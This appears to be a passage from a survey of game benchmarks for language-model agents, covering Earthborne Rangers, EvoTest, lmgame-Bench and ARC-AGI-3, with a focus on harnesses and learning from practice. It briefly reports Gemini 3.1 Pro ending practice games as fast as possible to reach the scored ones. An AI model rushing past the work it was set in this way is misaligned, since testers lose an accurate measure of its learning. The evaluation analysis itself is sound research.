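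Opus 5 found the answer while testing two wrong hypotheses. The first was that the crank turned the foyer, so the model set the diagram's east mark to green, went to look and found no change. The second was that the crank opened a lock elsewhere when the south mark was green. The model turned the crank again and went to check the lock, writing in its notes that the trip would also show whether the foyer's north arch had changed. The lock was still closed, but on the way back the model found the north arch open and corrected its causal diagram. The discovery was partly luck, though the model had planned to check the arch.

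The player has to solve a different puzzle for each of the three keys. The brass key requires putting out the torch so that glowing moss reveals a container, and the gold key requires ringing a bell near a secret compartment. Opus 5 had the most trouble with the silver key, which requires focusing light on a panel with a magnifying glass. It tried three wrong explanations and wasted seven turns. At one point it put down the lantern it needed as a light source and almost left without it.

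### How much each test can show

AgentOdyssey is better suited to comparing memory methods, because every method played the same six games under the same rules. Keeping the whole history scored highest in all six, which would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. But most scores come from one run, so small differences on a single game mean little. The six-game comparison also covers only GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, which are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

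James's log shows more closely how a model discovers a hidden cause, but it is weak evidence of how often Opus 5 would succeed, since a model that escapes in only 20% of runs could still escape in its first. James had also spent four months adding to the harness in response to failures in this one dungeon, and had changed it again the night before the successful run. Testing an older model in the final harness, or Opus 5 in a second dungeon that James had not used to adjust the harness, would help to show why the run succeeded.

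A model can't succeed at a new game by remembering a walkthrough of it. But Cui and colleagues point out that even an obscure game may enter the next training set once someone publishes transcripts, and they suggest having one model write new games for another to play, with a person in between. James had explained the round room online before Opus 5 solved it. James checked for hints leaking between parts of the harness, but that check would not show whether the posts were in the training data. Opus 5 was probably not recalling the answer, though, because it proposed two wrong hypotheses.

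A new game can still contain familiar kinds of puzzles. Magnifying glasses that focus light and secrets that appear in the dark are common in stories and games. AgentOdyssey's six games share 17 basic verbs, and players of many other games will recognise the workbenches, recipes and guardians. GPT-5 also wrote the games it played, so they may follow patterns it predicts well, but it did not outperform Claude Opus 4.6 on *Remnant*. Asking models about a game's recipes and maps before play can't detect this kind of advantage.

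A tester could measure it by making two versions of a puzzle with equally clear clues, one that follows convention and one that doesn't. In an invented example, the magnifying glass would open the panel by focusing light on it in the first version, and by making tiny writing on it readable in the second. If a model solved the first version much more often, convention would probably account for part of its success.

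## Earthborne Rangers: whether models improve with repeated play

People usually get better at a game by playing it again, and an agent that could do the same might learn an unfamiliar job from experience. Reflexion's retries tested a simple form of this, in rooms that stayed the same between attempts. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a harder test, launched in July 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which models play the same complicated board game ten times and only the last two playthroughs count.

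### How the test works

In *Earthborne Rangers*, the player explores a wilderness, gets past animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Nearly everything in the game happens through cards, so Epoch AI can present it as text. A full campaign covers 20 to 25 in-game days. The test uses the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because few people have written about it, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. It also requires little spatial reasoning, which rules out one common reason for low scores.

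A playthrough has 21 objectives, a mix of missions, rewards and notable events. The model has to discover what they are. It can read the rulebook, look up cards and use a tool that finds routes on the map. The model is told that the first eight playthroughs are for learning. A run's score is the better of the last two playthrough scores, and Epoch AI now averages five runs per model.

Taking the better of two playthroughs raises every score a little. If a player's results have a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two will average about 1.1 objectives above that player's mean. Human players were scored the same way, so the rule favours neither humans nor models unless one group's results vary more.

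A single playthrough is too long for the model to keep in full. When the record reaches a threshold, usually 250,000 tokens, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. The model can also write notes in files. These summaries and notes are its only memory of earlier playthroughs, because its weights don't change. Compaction happens several times per playthrough. At two per playthrough, about 15 summaries in a row would have to include a lesson from the first playthrough for the model to still have it when the scored playthroughs began, unless it had saved the lesson in its notes.

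### Fatigue

Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. An attack causes fatigue, which removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The deck therefore serves as the player's health and remaining time, as well as their supply of useful cards.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) compares how much fatigue different players take.

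| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

All three rows fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

The 1 is probably the card a player uses each round even without taking any fatigue. Over five days, the expert gets about 75 rounds to complete objectives, nearly twice as many as the two models, which get about 39.

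The formula also implies that the same cut in fatigue adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. Cutting fatigue from 3.5 to 2.5 adds 1.5 rounds per day, while cutting it from 2.1 to 1.1 adds 3.7. A player who is still learning to avoid fatigue may therefore see little benefit at first.

An expert uses a few cards each round to deal with threats and then pursues objectives with the rest. The models often went straight for the objectives and took avoidable fatigue. Epoch AI considers this habit the main limit on their scores.

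Low fatigue can come from ending a game early as well as from good play, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro took very little fatigue in playthroughs 21 to 24 of a 30-playthrough run because it was ending each game as fast as it could to reach the scored ones, which wasted four of its 24 practice games.

### The results in July 2026

At launch, each run lasted 10 or 30 playthroughs, and only the last fifth counted toward the score. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the expert score of 20 objectives, which was based on one experienced player's recollection of a recent game.

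Epoch AI expects that the models did better than many newcomers, who it guesses would complete between 0 and 8 objectives the first time, mostly towards the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they started higher and did not improve more with practice. Epoch AI ran each model only one to three times, so it could have missed a small improvement, but not one that closed much of the gap to the expert.

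The models were also weak at choosing decks. A player picks one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used its most-used type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and one model used the same type in all of them. Some older models tried more decks than Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 trying four to five times as many.

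Choosing a deck resembles choosing between the slot machines in SmartPlay, but with 32 options instead of two and hours of play for each try. Keeping one deck for a few games is reasonable, because a player who changes decks every time can't easily tell whether a better score came from the deck or from better play. But a model that never tries a second deck can't find out that its first was poor.

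To learn from practice, a player has to work out useful lessons and then apply them. Epoch AI tested the second part separately by giving models a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. With the guide, models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough runs but were still well below the expert. So better notes alone would not have brought these models to the expert's level. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions, which raised scores more. The first guide evidently fell short partly because models could not turn general advice into moves, much as weaker models in TextQuests could not use the hint booklets.

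Epoch AI interpreted the launch results as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they have seen in training. It had also let them run code and tried the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex, without a significant gain. But these were informal experiments, and later changes to the harness did make a difference.

### Thirteen human players and the learning score

Between July 15 and August 15, 2026, Epoch AI tested people under conditions close to the models'. It recruited 15 participants from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks. Two dropped out early and were not counted, leaving 13. Participants played through a text interface built on the same game engine. They were paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for completing 10 objectives or 50% for completing 15. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

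The median of this group is the result of the seventh-best of its 13 players. Some of them already knew the game and others didn't, so the median doesn't represent beginners or experts specifically, and recruiting a few different players could have changed it noticeably.

To measure improvement separately from skill, Epoch AI calculates a learning score:

learning score = best of two scored playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs with almost no practice

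For a model, the second number comes from a separate run in which it starts afresh, gets only two playthroughs, and is told to score as high as possible immediately. A person can't forget the game and start again, so for people Epoch AI subtracts the best score of the first two playthroughs from the best of the final two.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Player | Two playthroughs with almost no practice | Two scored playthroughs after practice | Learning score |
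|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 and 9 | 12 and 14 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Model B | 15 and 16 | 16 and 14 | 16 − 16 = 0 |
| Person C | 3 and 5 | 11 and 13 | 13 − 5 = 8 |

Model B plays better than any other model in the table but shows no measurable learning. A learning score can also be negative, either by chance or because the model wrote wrong lessons in its notes and then followed them.

Person C's learning score of 8 may be too high. Participants knew that their first playthroughs would not count, so C might have spent them exploring. If C had aimed for objectives from the start and completed 7, the score would have been 6. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem, but it read the transcripts and found that people made an earnest effort from the beginning. Participants could also stop practising early by declaring that their next two games would count. Someone who waited until they felt ready would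 have had an advantage over a model on a fixed schedule.

Chance also affects the models' learning scores. Suppose a model's result varies between runs with a standard deviation of three objectives. With five runs of each kind, the learning score would have a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9, so a gain of 2 could easily be luck, though a gain of 5 would probably be real.

In July, Epoch AI found learning scores that were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Epoch AI tried several settings, so the highest gain is likely due in part to luck.

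Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of 5, unless that gain came from a setting outside the standard test. Either way, the launch headline no longer describes the best models. If the human learning scores are inflated, the gap between these models and people is even smaller than reported.

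### How compaction can hide ability

A higher compaction threshold lets a model keep more of the original record, which might help it play better. On July 27, Epoch AI raised the threshold from 250,000 tokens to about 90% of each model's context window. It then tested five models at both settings.

| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 percentage points | +2.8 |
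| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Three of the differences are smaller than one objective and may be chance. The other two are large. GPT-5.5 did better at the lower threshold and Fable 5 at the higher one, so testing at only one threshold would have underestimated one of them. When both models move from the higher threshold to the lower one, GPT-5.5 gains 25.2 points relative to Fable 5. This equals 5.3 objectives, more than Opus 5.5 gained from practice.

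A likely explanation is that a long record contains useful details but also makes it easier for a model to lose track of events, as models did in TextQuests. Frequent summaries would reduce that problem, but they also delete details. This loss does more harm to a model that can use a long record well, as Fable 5 apparently can.

In August, Epoch AI began to report the better of the two results for each model. This avoids understating a model's ability but slightly inflates the scores, because the better of two noisy averages is partly luck. Since September, it has saved money by running each model at only one setting, which is 250,000 tokens for most models and 90% of the context window for the Claude Fable series. If another company's next model also works best with a long record, the 250,000-token setting will understate its ability, and only a second run with a longer record would show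 this.

### The outside audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test. The auditors praised it as a test of playing a game but were more critical of it as a test of continual learning, meaning learning while a model is in use. They concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but made models look less able than they were. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

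| The auditors' objection or suggestion | Epoch AI's reply |
|---|---|
| Only notes and summaries can carry lessons forward, so test models without one or both | Partly accepted: it compares long runs with two-playthrough runs |
| Models leave contradictions in their notes and fill them with anecdotes, so make them reorganise the notes regularly | Declined: keeping good notes is part of what the test should measure |
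| Give models many more playthroughs | Declined: runs of 18 cost much more and had little effect |
| Warn models before compaction, and compact between games | Declined: coping with compaction is also an ability |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined: most users would rely on each company's own method |

The first reply doesn't answer the auditors' question. A two-playthrough run measures how much a model gains from practice overall, but it leaves both notes and summaries on, so it can't show which of them causes the gain. Epoch AI says that turning both off would make the test impractical, because models compact their context several times in each playthrough. It could instead delete the notes just before the two scored games. If the gain then disappeared, that would show that the notes were responsible.

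Most of the other objections are about whether the test should measure what a model could do with good support or what it does on its own. Epoch AI chose to measure what it does on its own, and concedes that the test probably doesn't show the upper limit of models' ability to learn. The choice is defensible because an agent in a real job may get no warning before its record shrinks. But a flat score in July showed only that models did not learn from practice with the notes they chose to keep, not that they were unable to learn.

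The fifth objection affects comparisons between companies. One model may outscore another simply because it came with a better summarising service. This matters a great deal to someone asking which model learns better, though it makes little difference to someone choosing a product.

### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Scores rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra because it exploited one very strong card to get a perfect score in more than half its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's reports. The card lets a player skip much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it too, but none had discovered how much it could do.

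In September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and all reference material. It called Astra's strategy legitimate and noted that the best human player had used the same card, but it did not want the result to depend on finding "one weird trick". Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so Epoch AI expects older results to remain comparable.

Astra's strategy was good play, and a person who did the same would deserve credit for it. The model chose a card that any player could choose, without tampering with the score or using a bug. Building the deck is one of the most important decisions in the game, and earlier models had been particularly bad at exploring their options for it.

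There are still good reasons to ban the card. Once a player knows the trick, most games end near 21, leaving little room to measure further improvement. The trick also lets a player do well by making a single discovery instead of learning many small lessons about fatigue and travel. A model might make that discovery by reading the card list before its first game, which would take good reasoning but no practice. To check this, a tester could allow the card and compare two-playthrough runs with ten-playthrough runs. If Astra did equally well in both, it would have worked out the trick almost at once.

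A high score alone doesn't show that a model improves with repeated play. Epoch AI also reports that the leading models of a few months earlier could barely beat the card game *Slay the Spire*, while current ones win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Those gains came from one model to the next, and could have occurred even if no single model improved with practice.

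The ban also complicates the comparison with people. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, leading models have averaged more than the median human participant and have occasionally matched the best one. But the people played before the ban, and the best of them reached 21 with the card, so a model that reaches 21 without it has done something harder.

If Epoch AI banned every strategy that worked too well, the test would gradually come to include only things models can't yet do. Epoch AI plans to reduce some of this risk by running new models both with and without the card. It also plans runs in which a lead agent can send up to four helpers to play separate games at the same time. Models had tended to repeat the same strategy, and helpers might try different ones.

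### Fifty attempts at the same Jericho game

In EBR-bench, the model has to manage its own learning. Another approach is to build a harness that does much of the learning for the model. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for such harnesses, Jericho Test-Time Learning (J-TTL). An agent plays one Jericho game 50 times, always from the same starting position and for up to 110 steps each time. The six games are *Detective*, *Library*, *Balances*, *Temple*, *Zork I* and *Zork III*.

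The result is the agent's average share of the maximum score over all its attempts:

AUC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K)] / (K × Rmax)

Here R(e) is the score in attempt e, K is the number of attempts and Rmax is the highest possible score. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because the sum measures the area under a graph of the scores. Unlike Epoch AI's learning score, AUC reflects both skill and improvement. An agent that scores 50% every time gets 0.5, and so does one that climbs steadily from 0% to 100%. An agent's AUC therefore has to be compared with the result of an agent that doesn't learn.

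He and colleagues' own harness, EvoTest, uses two models. The first plays the game. After each attempt, the second reads the transcript and proposes changes:

- new strategic advice in the player's prompt;
- updated records of which commands earned points and which led nowhere;
- different settings, such as how random the player's choices are;
- new rules for consulting the records, and code that recognises milestones in the game.

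The harness then has to choose between the version it has just used and the new ones. It picks the version with the highest value of

average score so far + β√(log N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of attempts so far, n is how often the harness has tried this version, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is larger for versions with few trials, so the harness sometimes tests a new idea instead of always keeping the one with the best record.

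These are AUC values, as percentages, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player. The reinforcement-learning row uses Qwen3-32B, an open model, because that method changes the model's weights.

| How the agent learns between attempts | *Detective* | *Zork I* | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 21 | 3 | 11 |
| Reads the transcripts of earlier attempts | 25 | 4 | 13 |
| Reads a running summary of them | 45 | 12 | 25 |
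| Reflexion | 58 | 9 | 32 |
| EvoPrompt, which improves only the prompt | 65 | 10 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B) | 55 | 7 | 30 |
| EvoTest | 94 | 14 | 47 |

EvoTest did best on all six games, and no other method won *Detective* or *Library*. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the player, the averages were similar, at 12% without learning and 50% with EvoTest.

Raw transcripts hardly helped, although they contained everything the agent had seen until the context window filled up. A summary of the same attempts doubled the average. So the agent's main problem was extracting lessons from its experience, and the harness helped most when another step extracted them. When He and colleagues tested EvoTest with parts removed, removing the rewritten prompt lowered the result on *Detective* the most, from 94% to 52%. Removing the records of good and bad commands lowered it only to 82%.

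The second model was OpenAI's o3, which is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the small model Qwen3-8B replaced o3, the result on *Detective* dropped to 68%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from o3's general skill at adventure games, passed on as advice, rather than from what happened in the earlier attempts. On *Zork I*, for example, o3 scored 13.3% in TALES without any practice, close to the 14% here.

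The EvoTest paper reports a 57% advantage over reinforcement learning, the ratio of 47 to 30. Much of that advantage comes from the two methods using different models. When Qwen3-32B filled every role on three of the games, the advantage was 13%, with EvoTest averaging 0.35 and reinforcement learning 0.31. EvoTest is still much more practical, since an update takes 20 to 30 seconds, while a reinforcement learning update takes 5 to 10 minutes on four expensive graphics processors.

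Scores on *Zork I* remained low, averaging 14% (49 of 350 points) over 50 attempts and as many as 5,500 commands. This was still more than DRRN averaged after far more practice.

In J-TTL, as in Reflexion's retries, the game is the same on every attempt, so the agent can collect commands that worked until it has a walkthrough. He et al. acknowledge that a lesson such as "unlock door with key" might fail if the key were in a different room. In *Earthborne Rangers*, the player draws from a shuffled deck, so a list of past moves should be much less useful than understanding when to deal with a threat and when to ignore it. A version of J-TTL that moved the key between attempts would show how much EvoTest still improves when it can't just repeat commands that worked before.

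## What the games have in common, and what scores say about agents in other work

The table compares the main tests. "GPT-4-class" covers models from GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-4.1 (2025) that answer without a long chain of thought, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the ordinary mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A dash marks a missing result.

| Test | What the player doesn't know | Length | Help | Measure | GPT-4-class models | Strongest recent result |
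|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | Map, puzzles, uses of objects | About 400 steps to finish | None | Points out of 350 | 40 after 71 steps (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 350 within 500 steps (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| SmartPlay | Odds, an opponent's habits, what lies out of view | 4 to 10,000 steps | Manual, list of actions | Share of an expert's score | 0.32 on Crafter, 0.97 on slot machines (GPT-4) | – |
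| AgentBench puzzles | The story behind a strange event | Until the questions run out | Yes-or-no answers | Share of plot points found | 16.6% (GPT-4) | – |
| TALES, generated games | Mostly where things are | 6 to 42 steps on average | None | Share of the maximum | 76% to 95%, depending on the family (GPT-4.1) | 95% to 100% (Claude Opus 5) |
| TALES, Jericho games | Map, puzzles, uses of objects | Limit of 100 or 500 steps | None | Share of the maximum | 13.0% in 100 steps (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 24.9% in 100 steps, 66.9% in 500 (GPT-6 Astra) |
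| TextQuests without hints | Map, puzzles, uses of objects | Limit of 500 steps | Restore command, printed extras | Game progress | 22.8% (GPT-4.1) | 37.8% (GPT-5, in 2025) |
| NetHack | A new dungeon every time | 10,000 to 100,000 steps | List of actions (in BALROG) | People's chance of winning from the same point | 0.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | One win in three games (GPT-6 Astra, in its own harness) |
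| *Remnant* in AgentOdyssey | Map, recipes and rules of a new game | Limit of 500 steps | Depends on the memory method | Main-quest stages out of 24 | – | Well behind a person's 9 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| James's dungeon | What a distant crank does | 48 turns at best | Map, list of hypotheses, causal diagram | Escape | – | Escaped in 76 turns (Claude Opus 5) |
| *Earthborne Rangers* | The objectives and a good strategy | Ten playthroughs | Rulebook, the model's own notes | Objectives out of 21 | – | 21 in over half of attempts, with a card now banned (GPT-6 Astra) |

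The results in the two columns were rarely obtained with the same harness or step limit, so better models don't explain the whole difference between them. On the Jericho games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra are 12 points apart after 100 steps each. Letting GPT-6 Astra continue to 500 steps adds another 42 points.

Today's models seem to have more trouble with long games than with unfamiliar ones. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the short Jericho games than on the long ones. GPT-5 finished one of AgentOdyssey's new games, and Claude Opus 5 escaped from a dungeon that had no walkthrough. But longer games also contain more puzzles, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

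### Four recurring failures

In nearly every test, models lose track of the game's state, repeat actions, explore poorly and make little use of feedback. Experiments that changed only the model or only the harness provide the best evidence on what reduces these failures.

Models lose track of the state partly because of the harness. In AgentOdyssey, GPT-5 got about twice as far when it could read its whole history as when it could read only the last five steps. But a longer record doesn't help a model that overlooks what is in it, as with the matchbook in TextQuests. Models also differ in how well they use a long record, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did in *Earthborne Rangers*.

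Stronger models mostly repeat themselves less. In TALES, where the harness stayed almost the same, the best models repeated failed commands or tried to use objects that weren't there much less often than the typical model. A harness can still cause repetition, as the command filter did for o3-pro in *Zork I*.

Models were late to improve at exploring. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was still trying fewer kinds of deck in *Earthborne Rangers* than some older models had, and in NetHack a ready-made "explore" skill explored for the models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, explores much better by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This standard is fairly demanding because the median covers only people who completed the level.

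Better harnesses and better models have both helped agents use feedback. EvoTest's harness helped Gemini 2.5 Flash by having a second model turn Flash's earlier attempts into advice. In *Earthborne Rangers*, models have to write their own advice, and practice did not help the leading models of July but did help those of October.

A harness can also determine whether a test measures anything. *lmgame-Bench* ran 13 models on six video games with and without a harness that describes the screen in text, records recent moves and adds reflections written by o3. Without the harness, 40% of the runs by models that can read images did no better than random play. With it, 86.7% of runs beat random play. The harness helped strong models more. On *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, o3's score rose from 2 to 8, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0. On the number puzzle *2048*, the records and reflections raised GPT-4o's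 score from 70 to 107, only slightly above random play's 100.

### Whether game scores predict other scores

If a game measures an ability that matters elsewhere, models that play it well should also do well on other tasks. Epoch AI plots each model's *Earthborne Rangers* score against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for general capability. A line on the chart shows the score predicted from the index, so a model above the line plays better than its general capability would suggest. Epoch AI doesn't report a correlation for this chart, and a model's distance from the line is hard to interpret because changing the compaction threshold alone moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points.

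Benchmarks in general agree well on how models rank. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although Epoch AI's page later swaps these two figures. Some pairs may share as few as five models, and two random orderings of five models would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

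Even a solid correlation of 0.73 wouldn't show that two tests share a particular skill, because general capability alone could produce it. The benchmarks' median correlation with the Epoch index is 0.90. Two tests that each correlated at 0.90 with general capability and had nothing else in common would still correlate at about 0.81 with each other (0.90 × 0.90). The 0.90 is somewhat too high because the index includes these benchmarks, but even 0.85 would give 0.72.

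The range of models matters too, as it did for Simon Says in TALES. Epoch AI points to the time-horizon test from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The test covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so we would learn very little from a correlation between *Zork I* scores and coding scores from 2023 to 2026. A more informative study would take models from the same few months with similar general scores, and check whether the better players also do better at long tasks outside games.

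*lmgame-Bench* looked for more specific links by comparing how eight models, ranging from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to o3, scored on its games and on 20 other benchmarks. The models' rankings on *Sokoban* were similar to their rankings on maths and coding tests. Their rankings on *Ace Attorney*, the courtroom game and the closest of the six to a text adventure, were most similar to those on a language test.

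These links are plausible, but eight models are too few to establish them. The researchers excluded *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores varied too much, leaving 100 pairs of a game and a benchmark. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and about five of 100 unrelated pairs would pass that threshold by chance. Each model also played *Ace Attorney* only once, and two of the eight scored zero while two tied for first.

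The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, maths and coding.

predicted rank = offset + Σ (weight × benchmark result)

The predictions correlated 0.93 with the actual results on *Sokoban* and 0.85 on *Ace Attorney*, but only 0.25 on *2048*. The high values are weak evidence for the formula, because it adjusts six numbers to fit only eight models. In an ordinary regression, five random predictors would explain 5/7 of the variation among eight models on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, and if the method ruled out negative weights, random predictors would fit somewhat less well. Still, a convincing test would use the formula to predict the results of models that the researchers had not used to set the weights.

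### Training on a game and testing elsewhere

Training experiments can show more directly whether a skill carries over. *lmgame-Bench* used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on *Sokoban* with a 6 × 6 board, and another copy on *Tetris* with a 4 × 4 board and two kinds of block. It then tested both copies on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product. The table shows the results in percent.

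| Task | Before training | After *Sokoban* | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Tetris*, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional layout | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
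| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

After *Sokoban* training, the model did much better at Blocksworld when it was shown the blocks as a layout, but no better when it read about them in sentences. The researchers conclude that planning skills carried over, but better planning should have improved both results. The model may instead have learned to read positions from a grid, which would be of little use in *Zork I*.

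That explanation doesn't cover WebShop, which has no game board, yet the model's result there more than doubled. Something else must have carried over, perhaps the habit of giving a usable answer at every turn of a long exchange. Researchers could test this by training a third copy of the model for just as long on a multi-turn task that isn't a game. If its WebShop result rose as much, the improvement would not be due to the games themselves.

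Training made the model better at games but not at maths, where it already scored almost 90%. Its results on database queries, a common kind of office work, fell.

Transfer between games was also uneven. Training on *Sokoban* nearly doubled the result on *Tetris*, while training on *Tetris* barely helped with *Sokoban*. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for simple word games whose scores depend on how well a language model can predict a text. Practice on "Single Text" helped with "Dex Texts" more than practice on "Dex Texts" helped with "Single Text".

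Even if training on text games made agents much better at other work, that would not make game scores good predictors of how well agents do that work. An agent that can't play the games may still be excellent at the other work.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small, turn-based puzzle games with no story or instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. A language model receives each picture as a grid of text characters. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a baseline from about 500 members of the public. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

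ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why both models scored under 1%, and describes failures much like those in text games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one control rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined these facts to paint the required pattern. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as *Tetris*. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept the theory and got stuck on the second level. ARC Prize concluded that the models noticed what their actions did but couldn't fit these observations into a world model.

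The harness partly caused the low scores, at least for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

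OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, about 10 points higher than the model.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard harness without settings specific to one company keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard harness, which is better for comparing models, and the adapted kind, which is closer to what a customer would use.

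TextQuests may have a milder form of the same problem, because its harness keeps a short explanation of each command but not the chain of thought. No one has published a comparison of GPT-5's scores with and without its reasoning kept.

| OpenAI model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
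| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and changing the harness then added 37. That headline overstates the harness's effect, because the better model accounts for more than half of the difference when the model change is counted first.

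GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings also show how much the record matters. In the adapted harness, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% with maximum reasoning, 17.5% with low reasoning and 35.2% with none. Low reasoning was oddly worse than none, possibly because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

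A low score shows a lasting limit only if the harness did not cause it and later models will fail in the same way. For ARC-AGI-3, both assumptions proved wrong within about six months. Later results have also weakened similar claims about text games. In July, Epoch AI took the flat scores in *Earthborne Rangers* as a sign that more computation during play doesn't overcome every weakness. By the autumn, leading models' average scores were higher than the median human participant's.

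The low scores still accurately measured how the models performed in those harnesses. A company that ran GPT-5.5 in a harness that discarded its reasoning would have had an agent with the same faults. Better settings alone would not have solved the problem, since they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games.

### Arguments for and against generalising from games

The main argument for generalising from games to work is that both require the same skills. Someone debugging an unfamiliar program has to explore it, remember what they have tried, form a theory and drop it when a test contradicts it. So does a player facing the crank in James's dungeon. ARC Prize argues that agents at work will meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools, and will often fail there in the same ways as in the replays.

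Epoch AI makes a similar case for *Earthborne Rangers*, arguing that learning a new job and learning a new game both require figuring something out from scratch. It also warns that a model that learns well from experience could acquire dangerous abilities after its release, which pre-release tests would miss.

Text games also share a formal model with other agent tasks. Côté and colleagues described text games as partially observable Markov decision processes, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the environments of web, coding and office agents the same way. But this model is general enough to fit a thermostat, so sharing it is weak evidence that the tasks require similar skills.

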